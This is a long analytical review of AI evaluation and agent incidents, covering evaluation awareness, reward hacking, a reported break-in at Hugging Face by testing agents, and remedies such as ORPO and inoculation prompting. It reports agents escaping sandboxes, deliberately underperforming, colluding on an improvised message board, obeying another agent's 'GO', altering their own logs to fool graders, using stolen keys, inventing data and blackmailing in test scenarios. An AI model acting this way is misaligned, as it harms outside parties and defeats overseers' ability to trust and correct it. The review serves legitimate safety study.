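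A model's tools determine which failures are possible. Without internet access, a model cannot look up the solution, which was a common way to cheat in AISI's tests. Anthropic has temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, for security reasons. A later model could therefore have a lower cheating rate on a revised test partly because it cannot look up the solution.

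More effort gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If it had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking a rule at each obstacle, it would break at least one rule in 18 percent of runs with 20 obstacles and in 63 percent of runs with 100. In practice the chances are not independent, because an agent that has worked around one obstacle may be more likely to work around the next, but the risk should still rise with the number of obstacles. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring it.

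### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a harder problem because it can change the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, note that it has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. They study metagaming, the wider category of reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee a situation, whether or not it is a test. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during reinforcement learning for capabilities in o3 and newer models, and that the increase extended to games and capability tests. This is consistent with the work of Højmark and colleagues, who measured a growing tendency to favour graders in an o3 training run.

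Models now very often reason about whether they are being evaluated. In the work behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model that considers this possibility may not be sure of it, and might behave well for other reasons. Still, at that rate, evaluators have few runs without such reasoning to compare with the rest.

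An illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose that the 96 percent also applied to Anthropic's sandbox test. (It comes from a different test, so this is only an assumption.) Each row below would then produce the same overall rate of 3.1 percent:

| Failure rate when the model suspects a test | Failure rate when it does not | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1.6% | 39% | 3.1% |
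| 3.2% | 0% | 3.1% |

In the first row, suspicion makes no difference and the new model is much safer than Mythos 5. In the second, it is as likely as Mythos 5 to leave the sandbox when it does not suspect a test. Evaluators cannot tell these cases apart from the overall rate alone. They could report runs with and without suspicion separately, but only about 40 of 1,000 runs would be without suspicion. If none of those 40 failed, the true failure rate in that group could still be as high as 7 percent at 95 percent confidence. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down, which would put its run in the wrong group.

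*How we measure alignment* reports a result in the direction of the third row, though one would expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production (real use) than in comparable test cases. OpenAI says that what a model believes the test is measuring can help explain the difference. For example, a model might take a warning in an artificial task for part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was still useful for ranking models even though it didn't accurately measure how often they respected warnings in production.

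This finding concerns warnings, and other behaviour may shift the other way. In its risk report, Anthropic raises the possibility of a model deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous capabilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce later monitoring (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). In a July 2026 test, Mythos 5 attacked real people, often while reasoning that they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation.

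Evaluation awareness also complicates comparisons between generations. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores therefore mean that OpenAI is losing ground. His argument assumes that awareness improves scores, which the result on warnings puts in doubt. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, raises a related problem with the previous generation. Sol metagamed in nearly all its runs on one test with a planted temptation, so almost all its good behaviour there came from runs in which it was thinking about the test.

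Building tests from real use can make them harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point. For tasks with tools, another model simulates the tools' responses. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* compares how well this method and a set of deliberately challenging prompts predicted the rates of unwanted behaviour later seen in production. Among 13 categories in which the rate changed by a factor of more than 1.5, replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12. The challenging prompts were right in 7, about as many as expected by chance. Although 13 is a small sample, random guessing would get 12 or more right only about once in 600 tries. In agent tasks, however, an inconsistent response from a simulated tool can reveal that the environment is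 artificial.

### From a rate to a risk

A low rate can still mean many failures. As an illustration, suppose that an agent departs seriously from its instructions in 0.01 percent of runs, and that people start ten million runs. The expected number of failures is

$$0.0001 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000.$$

The rate can be that low in use and still be much higher in a test. If one run in 310 gave the agent an opportunity like those in Anthropic's weakened sandbox, and the agent took 3.1 percent of those opportunities, the overall rate would be 0.01 percent. Multiplying 3.1 percent by the number of runs would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger, unless every run contained such an opportunity.

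A failure rate of 0.01 percent is hard to confirm with ordinary testing. By the missed-state formula, evaluators would need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was no higher. After 1,000 clean runs, it could still be 0.3 percent, or 30,000 failures in ten million. Counting failures also doesn't measure their severity. Most might be trivial, while one could matter more than all the others together. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four serious incidents from a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems.

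To judge the overall danger, a company has to combine failure rates with evidence about what its models could do and what would stop them. Anthropic attempts this for misalignment in high-stakes settings in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent or limit much of the harm. Anthropic lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

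METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

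The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The agreement between the two organisations is therefore narrower than it looks. Anthropic's case relies partly on evidence that its models are well behaved, while METR's relies mostly on what the models cannot yet do. That evidence weakens as models become more capable, even if their failure rates stay the same.

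## Incident reports: agents that exceeded their task on real systems

Incident reports cover unplanned failures outside the situations evaluators chose to measure, sometimes on systems whose owners had no part in any test. The best documented case dates from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was supposed to work alone on separate exercises in a closed environment. Instead, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police, believing people had done it, according to KUCB's *OpenAI models hacked into another AI company by themselves* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

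Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report, which also examines how it had trained the models. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

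### What training had rewarded

After the attack, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training for similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it into its submission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter companion to the technical report, quotes the agent's reasoning, in which it asked itself whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." The agent received a positive reward for the submission.

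In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time showing a particular date and hour. The interface had no way to set this time. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator control and changed the time, which also earned a reward.

Both are cases of the outer gap, because the reward depended on the result and not on how the agent got it. The timestamp task was also impossible to complete through the interface provided, so training could only reinforce some other way of doing it. Under the DeepSeek method, if all eight attempts fail honestly, each score equals the group average and nothing changes. If one succeeds by unintended means, it counts as +2.65 and each honest failure as −0.38. OpenAI's algorithm may differ, but any method that reinforces the higher-scoring attempts will favour cheating on a task that honest work cannot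 solve. OpenAI says that it tries to repair faulty tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

OpenAI then ran monitors over the agents' written reasoning from past training. Out-of-bounds probing, such as searching for hidden files or testing the limits of the tools, became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. Cheating also increased overall, though most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this began as a side effect of training agents to work together through an official collaboration tool. If so, the behaviour spread beyond the setting that rewarded it.

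OpenAI has no comparison run to show what would have happened if the graders had caught the shortcuts, because it did not design these training runs as experiments. The rate of probing could also have risen because tasks became harder or broke more often. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed to what the model did in July. Anthropic's experiment with 80 exploitable training environments makes this more plausible, because its model misbehaved more in simulated cybersecurity work after the training than before it.

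### A test with tasks no model had solved

The July test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a specified weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

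Many of the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had failed to solve were probably impossible to solve as intended. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that agents cannot exploit 30 to 40 percent of the target programs through the specified weakness. If the same share applies to OpenAI's 898 tasks, at least 269 were impossible in this sense. The models would then have passed at least 71 of those tasks before July, presumably by another route.

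Most agents never joined the message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, of which about 1,200 used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Assuming at least 20,000 agents in all, those are at most about 6 percent and 3.5 percent. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

OpenAI gave the agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to use the board. A longer run might give an agent more chances to come across the board. If that were the only reason, the rate of use per million tokens would stay the same as the budget grew. Repeated failure might also push an agent towards options it would not have considered at first. OpenAI reports that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time, and in Pan's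 experiments, GPT-3.5 broke more constraints when it met more errors. Both findings suggest that the number of chances is not the full explanation.

### Effort that earned no points

According to Greenblatt (2026), a short summary of the investigation, the agents took less than four hours to develop a way to cheat that could produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted those flags and passed.

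They kept going because they expected the grader to check more than the flag. Their instructions said that any approach that did not use the specified weakness would fail. Agents that had read the published ExploitGym paper also expected a grader to review their transcripts, but OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. Over the next few days, hundreds of agents worked on ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and some tried to alter the records of their own actions. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI concludes that none of this improved the agents' scores.

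The two reports give different reasons why the agents targeted Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, in the hope that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs. Both organisations accept that many agents already had the correct flag, which fits the second explanation better. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the motive it describes.

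The agents worked for days to satisfy a check that did not exist, because they believed it did. This suggests they had learned more than a habit of grabbing flags, since an agent with only that habit would have submitted one on the first day. Their behaviour resembles Højmark and colleagues' experiment, in which a model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about what graders reward. The warning in the instructions ruled out the easy cheat, but an agent with an impossible task would still get no credit for an honest answer.

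### What an admitted failure was worth

Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article of 16 October 2026, reports an argument by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They argue that an agent that could not solve a task received the same failing score whether it admitted this or the grader caught it cheating, so trying to cheat carried no extra penalty. Knox thinks this was probably one of the reasons for what the agents did.

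To see why, suppose that an agent has no honest way to solve its task. A pass earns 1 point, an admitted failure earns $h$, and a detected cheat loses $c$. If a cheat goes undetected with probability $q$, the expected score from trying it is

$$q - (1-q)\,c.$$

In the scoring that Knox and his co-authors describe, $h$ and $c$ are both zero. Cheating then has an expected score of $q$ and admitting failure scores zero, so cheating scores higher on average even if it has only a 1 percent chance of success.

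A penalty removes this advantage only if it is greater than $q/(1-q)$. A penalty of 0.06 is enough if the cheat works 5 percent of the time, but the penalty must exceed 9 if it works 90 percent of the time. Giving credit for an honest admission also helps. With a credit of $h = 0.2$ and a penalty of $c = 1$, cheating has a higher expected reward than admitting failure only if it goes undetected more than 60 percent of the time. However, the credit also reduces the gain from solving a task from 1 to 0.8, which slightly weakens the incentive to keep working on tasks that are hard but possible. OpenAI now says it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

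The argument needs care when applied to the July run, which was an evaluation, not training. The run's scores could affect the agents only through their expectations or through habits learned from training tasks with similar scoring. OpenAI's grader also did not check how an agent obtained its flag, so the penalty that mattered was the one the agents imagined. The newsletter EHO Musings likewise argues that declaring failure earned zero, at least in the agents' estimation.

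The calculation also assumes that only the score affects an agent's choice, which can't be true of every agent, because at least one refused to take part.

### Goals picked up from other agents

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that read about the break-in on the message board, called it "clearly unethical" and left. Another declined because the activity was outside its task and would affect a real production system. One agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but flagged this as possible social engineering and invited objections. Another agent told it not to send the email. A few agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

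Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 percent of them joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They took part because they expected the results to help the group cheat, and because they generally tended to help other agents.

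OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent paused after noting that its instructions covered the practice target and not an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second agent had no authority to give permission.

This is an example of the in-run gap, because the agent stated the limit correctly before crossing it. Of the three explanations for such a change, reinterpretation seems the most likely. The agent still remembered the rule, but a newer message changed what it took the rule to permit. Researchers could test this by restarting the run without the "GO" message. That would be difficult now, because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. Wijk and colleagues could not run it either.

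Other agents took on whole projects from one another. One agent with an especially large budget became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen runs, and nine of the agents had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing. Many of them believed they would fail anyway, because they had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and expected the grader to disqualify them for it, so volunteering was not necessarily a departure from pursuing a score. Recruiters told potential volunteers that they had already lost their chance of passing for this reason.

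Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Fortune (2026) that the models had never abandoned the goal OpenAI set them and had only pursued it in an unexpected way. On that view, the intrusion is the same kind of failure as the boat race, on a larger scale. The outer gap does describe most of it, since training had rewarded results that agents reached by forbidden routes, and the agents expected the test to give no credit for honest failure. But OpenAI also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. If OpenAI is right that the improvised message boards grew out of training with the official collaboration tool, that part belongs to the inner gap, because the agents carried a habit that suited training into a setting where the designers did not want it.

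### Other incidents

The disclosure led other developers to search their own records. Mowshowitz's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* reports that Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests and found that, because of a miscommunication, a test environment it believed was closed had open internet access in 141,006 runs. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes a similar attack by a Meta model and another by Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an AISI test.

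OpenAI has published shorter reports on individual cases. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* covers four cases that occurred in June, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* covers an earlier group of six. Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* includes a case in which a researcher stepped in while the agent was working. The table compares five of the cases.

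| Case | What the agent was asked to do | What it did | Closest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests (Mowshowitz) | Break into practice targets | Broke into real companies in three runs, and stopped in one of them on realising the target was real | Factual error at first, then outer |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 (Understanding AI) | Complete a difficult security exercise | Submitted malicious code to a real software project, whose owner rejected it | Outer |
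| Hospital data (Financiarul) | Give an answer for another model to grade | Got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds | Outer |
| County earnings (Financial Express) | Find earnings figures for a California county | Used someone's exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures | Outer |
| Mathematical proof (Playtech) | Build a proof locally, without using another team's work | Agreed, then went back to seeking the other team's work | In-run |

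The proof case is the clearest example of the in-run gap. The researcher had told the agent to drop its plan, and the agent had confirmed the instruction, so it did not have to infer the limit from what the researcher might want.

Anthropic's cases are harder to classify because the models began with a false belief. They thought the companies' systems were part of the exercise, which was a reasonable assumption in a test that was supposed to be closed. When the evidence pointed the other way, one model stopped but the other two continued, and one of them published a malicious software package that people or programs downloaded 15 times. Mowshowitz's account is not entirely consistent about what these two had understood. The introduction says they failed to realise their targets were real, probably through rationalisation, while a later heading says Claude Opus 4.7 did realise it and kept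 going. The distinction matters because better information can correct an honest mistake but won't stop a model that reasons its way past the evidence.

Mythos 5 also often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. If that belief explains the attack, then the attack came partly from a factual error and not only from an outer gap. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that the model had also created fake human identities to influence people. Newsday quoted AISI's incident report as saying that this deception had "emerged as a byproduct" of trying to complete a difficult task.

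The hospital case is unusual because it provides direct evidence about the grading model, which marked some answers correct and others incorrect but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. The agent questioned the ethics of its actions several times in its reasoning but did not stop. For the AISI and county-earnings cases, the label "outer" is inferred from the agent's behaviour, since it pursued the assigned result and ignored limits its designers would have wanted it to respect. Someone with access to the training records might classify these two cases differently.

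Financial Express describes an almost trivial case in which an agent had to list all lakes above a certain size. The agent worked out the right answer with a short program, but the task also required a source that a browser could open. The agent uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without telling the user. The citation met the formal requirement but gave the reader no independent evidence to check the answer against.

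Most of these cases come from tests or training. To study ordinary use, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, collected reports that users had posted on the social network X. It found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Caught Red-Handed'*. In one, a coding agent repeatedly told its user that it had fixed a fault in a dashboard, and invented data to make this look true. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold over those months. This does not show that agents became five times as likely to deceive, because more people were probably using them by the end, and more users may have known to post about such behaviour.

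### What a case report can establish

The well-documented July attack shows that at least one kind of harmful behaviour can happen outside an artificial scenario. Understanding AI notes that critics had dismissed earlier warnings because the simulations behind them seemed too contrived to predict real behaviour. The case also reveals a possible chain of causes, because investigators could follow individual agents from an impossible task to a search for shortcuts, then to the message board and finally to the attack.

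Case reports cannot show how often agents exceed their task. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI warns against using its reports to judge how often misalignment occurs. Anthropic's review is one of the few with a known number of runs. It found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, but most of those runs may never have come near a real company's systems. A meaningful rate would require knowing how many models had the opportunity to break in and declined it.

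The published cases are also a selected group. Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests because of what had happened at OpenAI, so the cases it found involved hacking. Detection can also be slow. OpenAI discovered three of the four June cases only in August or September. In one of them, a model searching for public information got into an organisation's internal system, copied 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell the evaluators. Benchmarks such as *CheatBench* (2026), which measures cheating across ten categories of work, are better for estimating how often agents misbehave.

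A single case also cannot show which cause was necessary. The July agents had impossible tasks, very large budgets, a way to communicate and a mistaken idea of the grader, all at once. Removing any one of these might have prevented the attack or made no difference. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the test, changing one condition at a time. OpenAI has begun this kind of work by repeating ExploitGym tasks with the prompts and software it uses in its products. Those prompts and software greatly reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure.

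The agents' mistaken belief about how the grader worked may well have been necessary for the attack. If they had known that the flag alone was enough, they would have had little reason to study the grader, which is what led to the attack. They would still have cheated, but probably without attacking anyone. This is an inference until someone runs the test with the grader's real rules in the instructions.

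Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the developers. Even the METR and Redwood investigation relied on OpenAI for data, and OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the text. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from exceptions they mark, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the account that training rewarded shortcuts and that the behaviour became more common. OpenAI has an interest in how the account portrays it, although this part is unflattering to the company.

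The independent investigation was limited to six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and they could not rule out that it had lied. Their counts of agents and messages are more reliable than their judgements about the agents' motives, which depend more on the model's reading of long passages of reasoning.

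METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This access would let outsiders check the earliest causes of the incident, for which the evidence is now weakest.

### Rare confluence or general pattern

OpenAI's technical report calls the intrusion an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists impossible tasks, persistence over very long runs, and messages from other agents that led models away from their goal.

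Others see it as an ordinary result of how developers train agents. In an essay of 11 September, quoted by Financiarul, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that he suspects graders had rewarded cheating they failed to notice. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* makes the same point about all automatic checks that examine only the final answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, traces a progression from the circling boat to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated attacks. MIRI's Nate Soares told an interviewer that nobody had instructed the models to cheat and that the models "didn't care".

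An instruction to hack does not fully explain what the agents did. OpenAI had asked them to exploit one specified weakness in a practice target, but some of them noted that Hugging Face was outside that assignment and attacked it anyway. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to talk of AI "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. The setting partly supports her view, since the agents were assigned to attack software and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its products use.

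OpenAI's claim of rarity is hard to support for the individual conditions behind the incident. Unsolved tasks made up more than a fifth of the test, and OpenAI had chosen the long budgets. Agents had been leaving each other messages in unauthorised places since May, and Moody describes another case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to leave messages. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

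The three conditions also make each other more likely. An impossible task tends to produce a long run, and a long run gives an agent more time to find other agents. If each condition held independently in 1 percent of runs, all three would coincide in one run in a million. If the first held in 1 percent of runs and each of the others had a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, all three would coincide in one run in 400.

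The smaller cases suggest that an agent can exceed its task without any such combination. The question about county earnings was routine, and the published description mentions no other agents, yet the model used a key that did not belong to it. In another June case, an agent that needed to buy something paid from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet it had found, after reasoning that the owner had probably abandoned it. The combination OpenAI describes is a reasonable explanation for why the July attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted for days, but it does not explain why so many agents, in such different tasks, treated an obstacle as something to get around. The critics' account of training offers an explanation, although the evidence connecting particular rewards to particular incidents still comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Some of the newest models may have less of this tendency.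 GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of only 0.8 percent on a benchmark by the startup Gray Swan, described in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, though models from several other developers had rates in double figures.

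## Tests of remedies, and the dispute over how far they can go

If training rewards shortcuts, the simplest response is to train less. Marklund and colleagues proved that a little optimisation against an imperfect proxy can still help, and the over-optimisation curves show the true score reaching a peak, where developers would want to stop. Developers can end training early or penalise KL divergence from the starting policy, though the penalty worked no better than ending early in the 2022 language-model study. Either way, they need a true score to find the peak, and they don't have one for most real work.

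A KL penalty can also miss large changes in what an agent does over many steps. Suppose that at each of 100 steps the starting policy has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving its assigned folder, and training raises this to 1 percent. The share of runs in which the agent leaves the folder rises from about 10 percent to 63 percent, but the KL divergence is only about 0.9, whereas the true score in the earlier worked example did not peak until the divergence reached 7.4. ORPO, a method by Laidlaw and colleagues, instead penalises changes in how often the agent reaches each combination of situation and action, so the extra visits outside the folder would directly increase the penalty.

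### Training for the worst plausible reward

ORPO still relies on a single proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent to do acceptably under many possible true rewards. They assume that developers have a reference policy, such as the model before this training, and a rough idea of how strongly the proxy and the true reward correlate when that policy acts. Many reward functions have the same correlation with the proxy. For each candidate policy, the method finds which of these reward functions would give the lowest return, and training raises this worst-case return.

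Let $P$ be a policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. Let $D$ be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far its visits to situations and actions differ from the reference policy's. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

$$rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D-P^2}.$$

The quantity $D-P^2$ is the part of the change in behaviour that contributes nothing to the proxy reward. The proxy does not show whether that part is good or bad, so the method assumes it is as bad as the correlation allows. With $r = 0.4$, a policy with $P = 1$ and $D = 1.04$ is guaranteed to raise the true reward by at least 0.22. A policy with twice the proxy gain but $D = 5$ could lower the true reward by as much as 0.12. This method therefore ranks the first policy higher, whereas ordinary training would favour the second.

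Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments. Three were the traffic, epidemic and blood glucose simulations that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had used. The others were a tomato-watering grid world and a language task in which a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. The method achieved higher worst-case returns than ORPO, but was only competitive on the actual true reward. The worst-case comparison favours the method, because it is designed to maximise worst-case return. A fairer test used 1,000 randomly drawn true rewards at each level of correlation in the traffic and epidemic simulations. Across a wide range of correlations, the method's returns were higher on average than ORPO's and varied less.

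The guarantee holds only for policies that stay within situations the reference policy sometimes reaches. In other situations, the worst plausible reward has no lower limit. Liu and colleagues excluded runs that reached such situations from the returns and reported separately how often policies reached them. They detected no such cases in the epidemic and glucose simulations, but acknowledge that their detection network may have missed rare ones. The method therefore shares the missed-state problem, because it depends on noticing situations that hardly ever occur. Applied strictly, the method also rules out anything the reference policy never does, including new ways of doing the job well.

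Developers also have to choose $r$, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do so. They used values from 0.3 to 0.9. Setting $r$ too high makes the guarantee false, and setting it too low makes the agent overcautious. A second version of the method reduces this caution by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. Its performance declined when the true reward used features that were missing from training, and designers often leave things out of a reward because they have not thought of them.

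### Grading how the work was done

KL penalties, ORPO and worst-case training all have published tests, but none of them changes what is graded. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI is expanding its graders for safe stopping, which assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. OpenAI has not published results for these graders.

The July agents' behaviour suggests that such graders could fail because they read the record of an agent's work, which gives the agent a reason to manipulate that record. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents tried to erase or alter their logs by abusing context compaction, injecting code into the evaluator's container and printing misleading output. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders read. OpenAI also points out that users sometimes want a hidden shortcut, so it is hard to define what a grader should penalise.

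Credit for stopping can lead agents to give up on hard tasks they might have solved. With the credit of 0.2 from the earlier example, an agent scores better on average by stopping whenever its chance of solving the task honestly is below 20 percent. Those tasks are at the edge of its ability, where developers most want it to keep trying. Giving the credit only when a task is broken would avoid this, but grading would then require knowing which tasks are broken. OpenAI knew which ExploitGym tasks its models had never solved, but not which of those were impossible rather than just hard. Developers could break some tasks on purpose, as Zhong and colleagues did for ImpossibleBench, and train on those. Better grading alone cannot settle whether agents trained this way would also stop on tasks that broke by accident, because that depends on how the training generalises.

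### Teaching reasons as well as answers

Other remedies aim to control what a model learns, whatever the reward. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, a model with access to tools could protect itself or its goal by sabotaging research, blackmailing someone or framing them for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22 percent of cases.

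Kutasov and colleagues blame a lack of coverage in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations without tools. They believe that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from pre-training, including fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the test, keeping only answers in which the model behaved well. They later rewrote the answers to include ethical reasons for that behavior. They also built a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

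| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in test-like scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The plain examples had surprisingly little effect, given that every one showed the model refusing a very similar temptation. The quality of the explanations also mattered a great deal for the advice data. In the final step of making that dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, almost as high as with no further training.

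In the more important comparison, a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misconduct, training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it removes little misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

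Training on documents can have a similar effect. In another of their experiments, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a related study by Chloe Li and colleagues, who trained open-weight models on documents explaining their intended values before showing them examples of good behaviour. Harmful actions in response to a threatened shutdown fell from 54 to 7 percent in one model and from 68 to 5 percent in another.

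In all these tests, an agent must either do something obviously wrong or give up its goal. In most cases of reward hacking, the choice is less dramatic, and training directly rewards the wrong option. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it.

### Permission to take the shortcut

If developers cannot find every loophole, they can try to limit what a model learns from exploiting one. In a method called inoculation prompting, they add a sentence to the training prompt saying that the shortcut is allowed, then leave it out when people use the model. In its 2025 experiment, Anthropic found that this permission sharply reduced the wider misalignment that followed from learning to hack. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the added sentence ties the bad behaviour to an instruction the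 model will not normally see in use, so ordinary prompts are less likely to trigger that behaviour.

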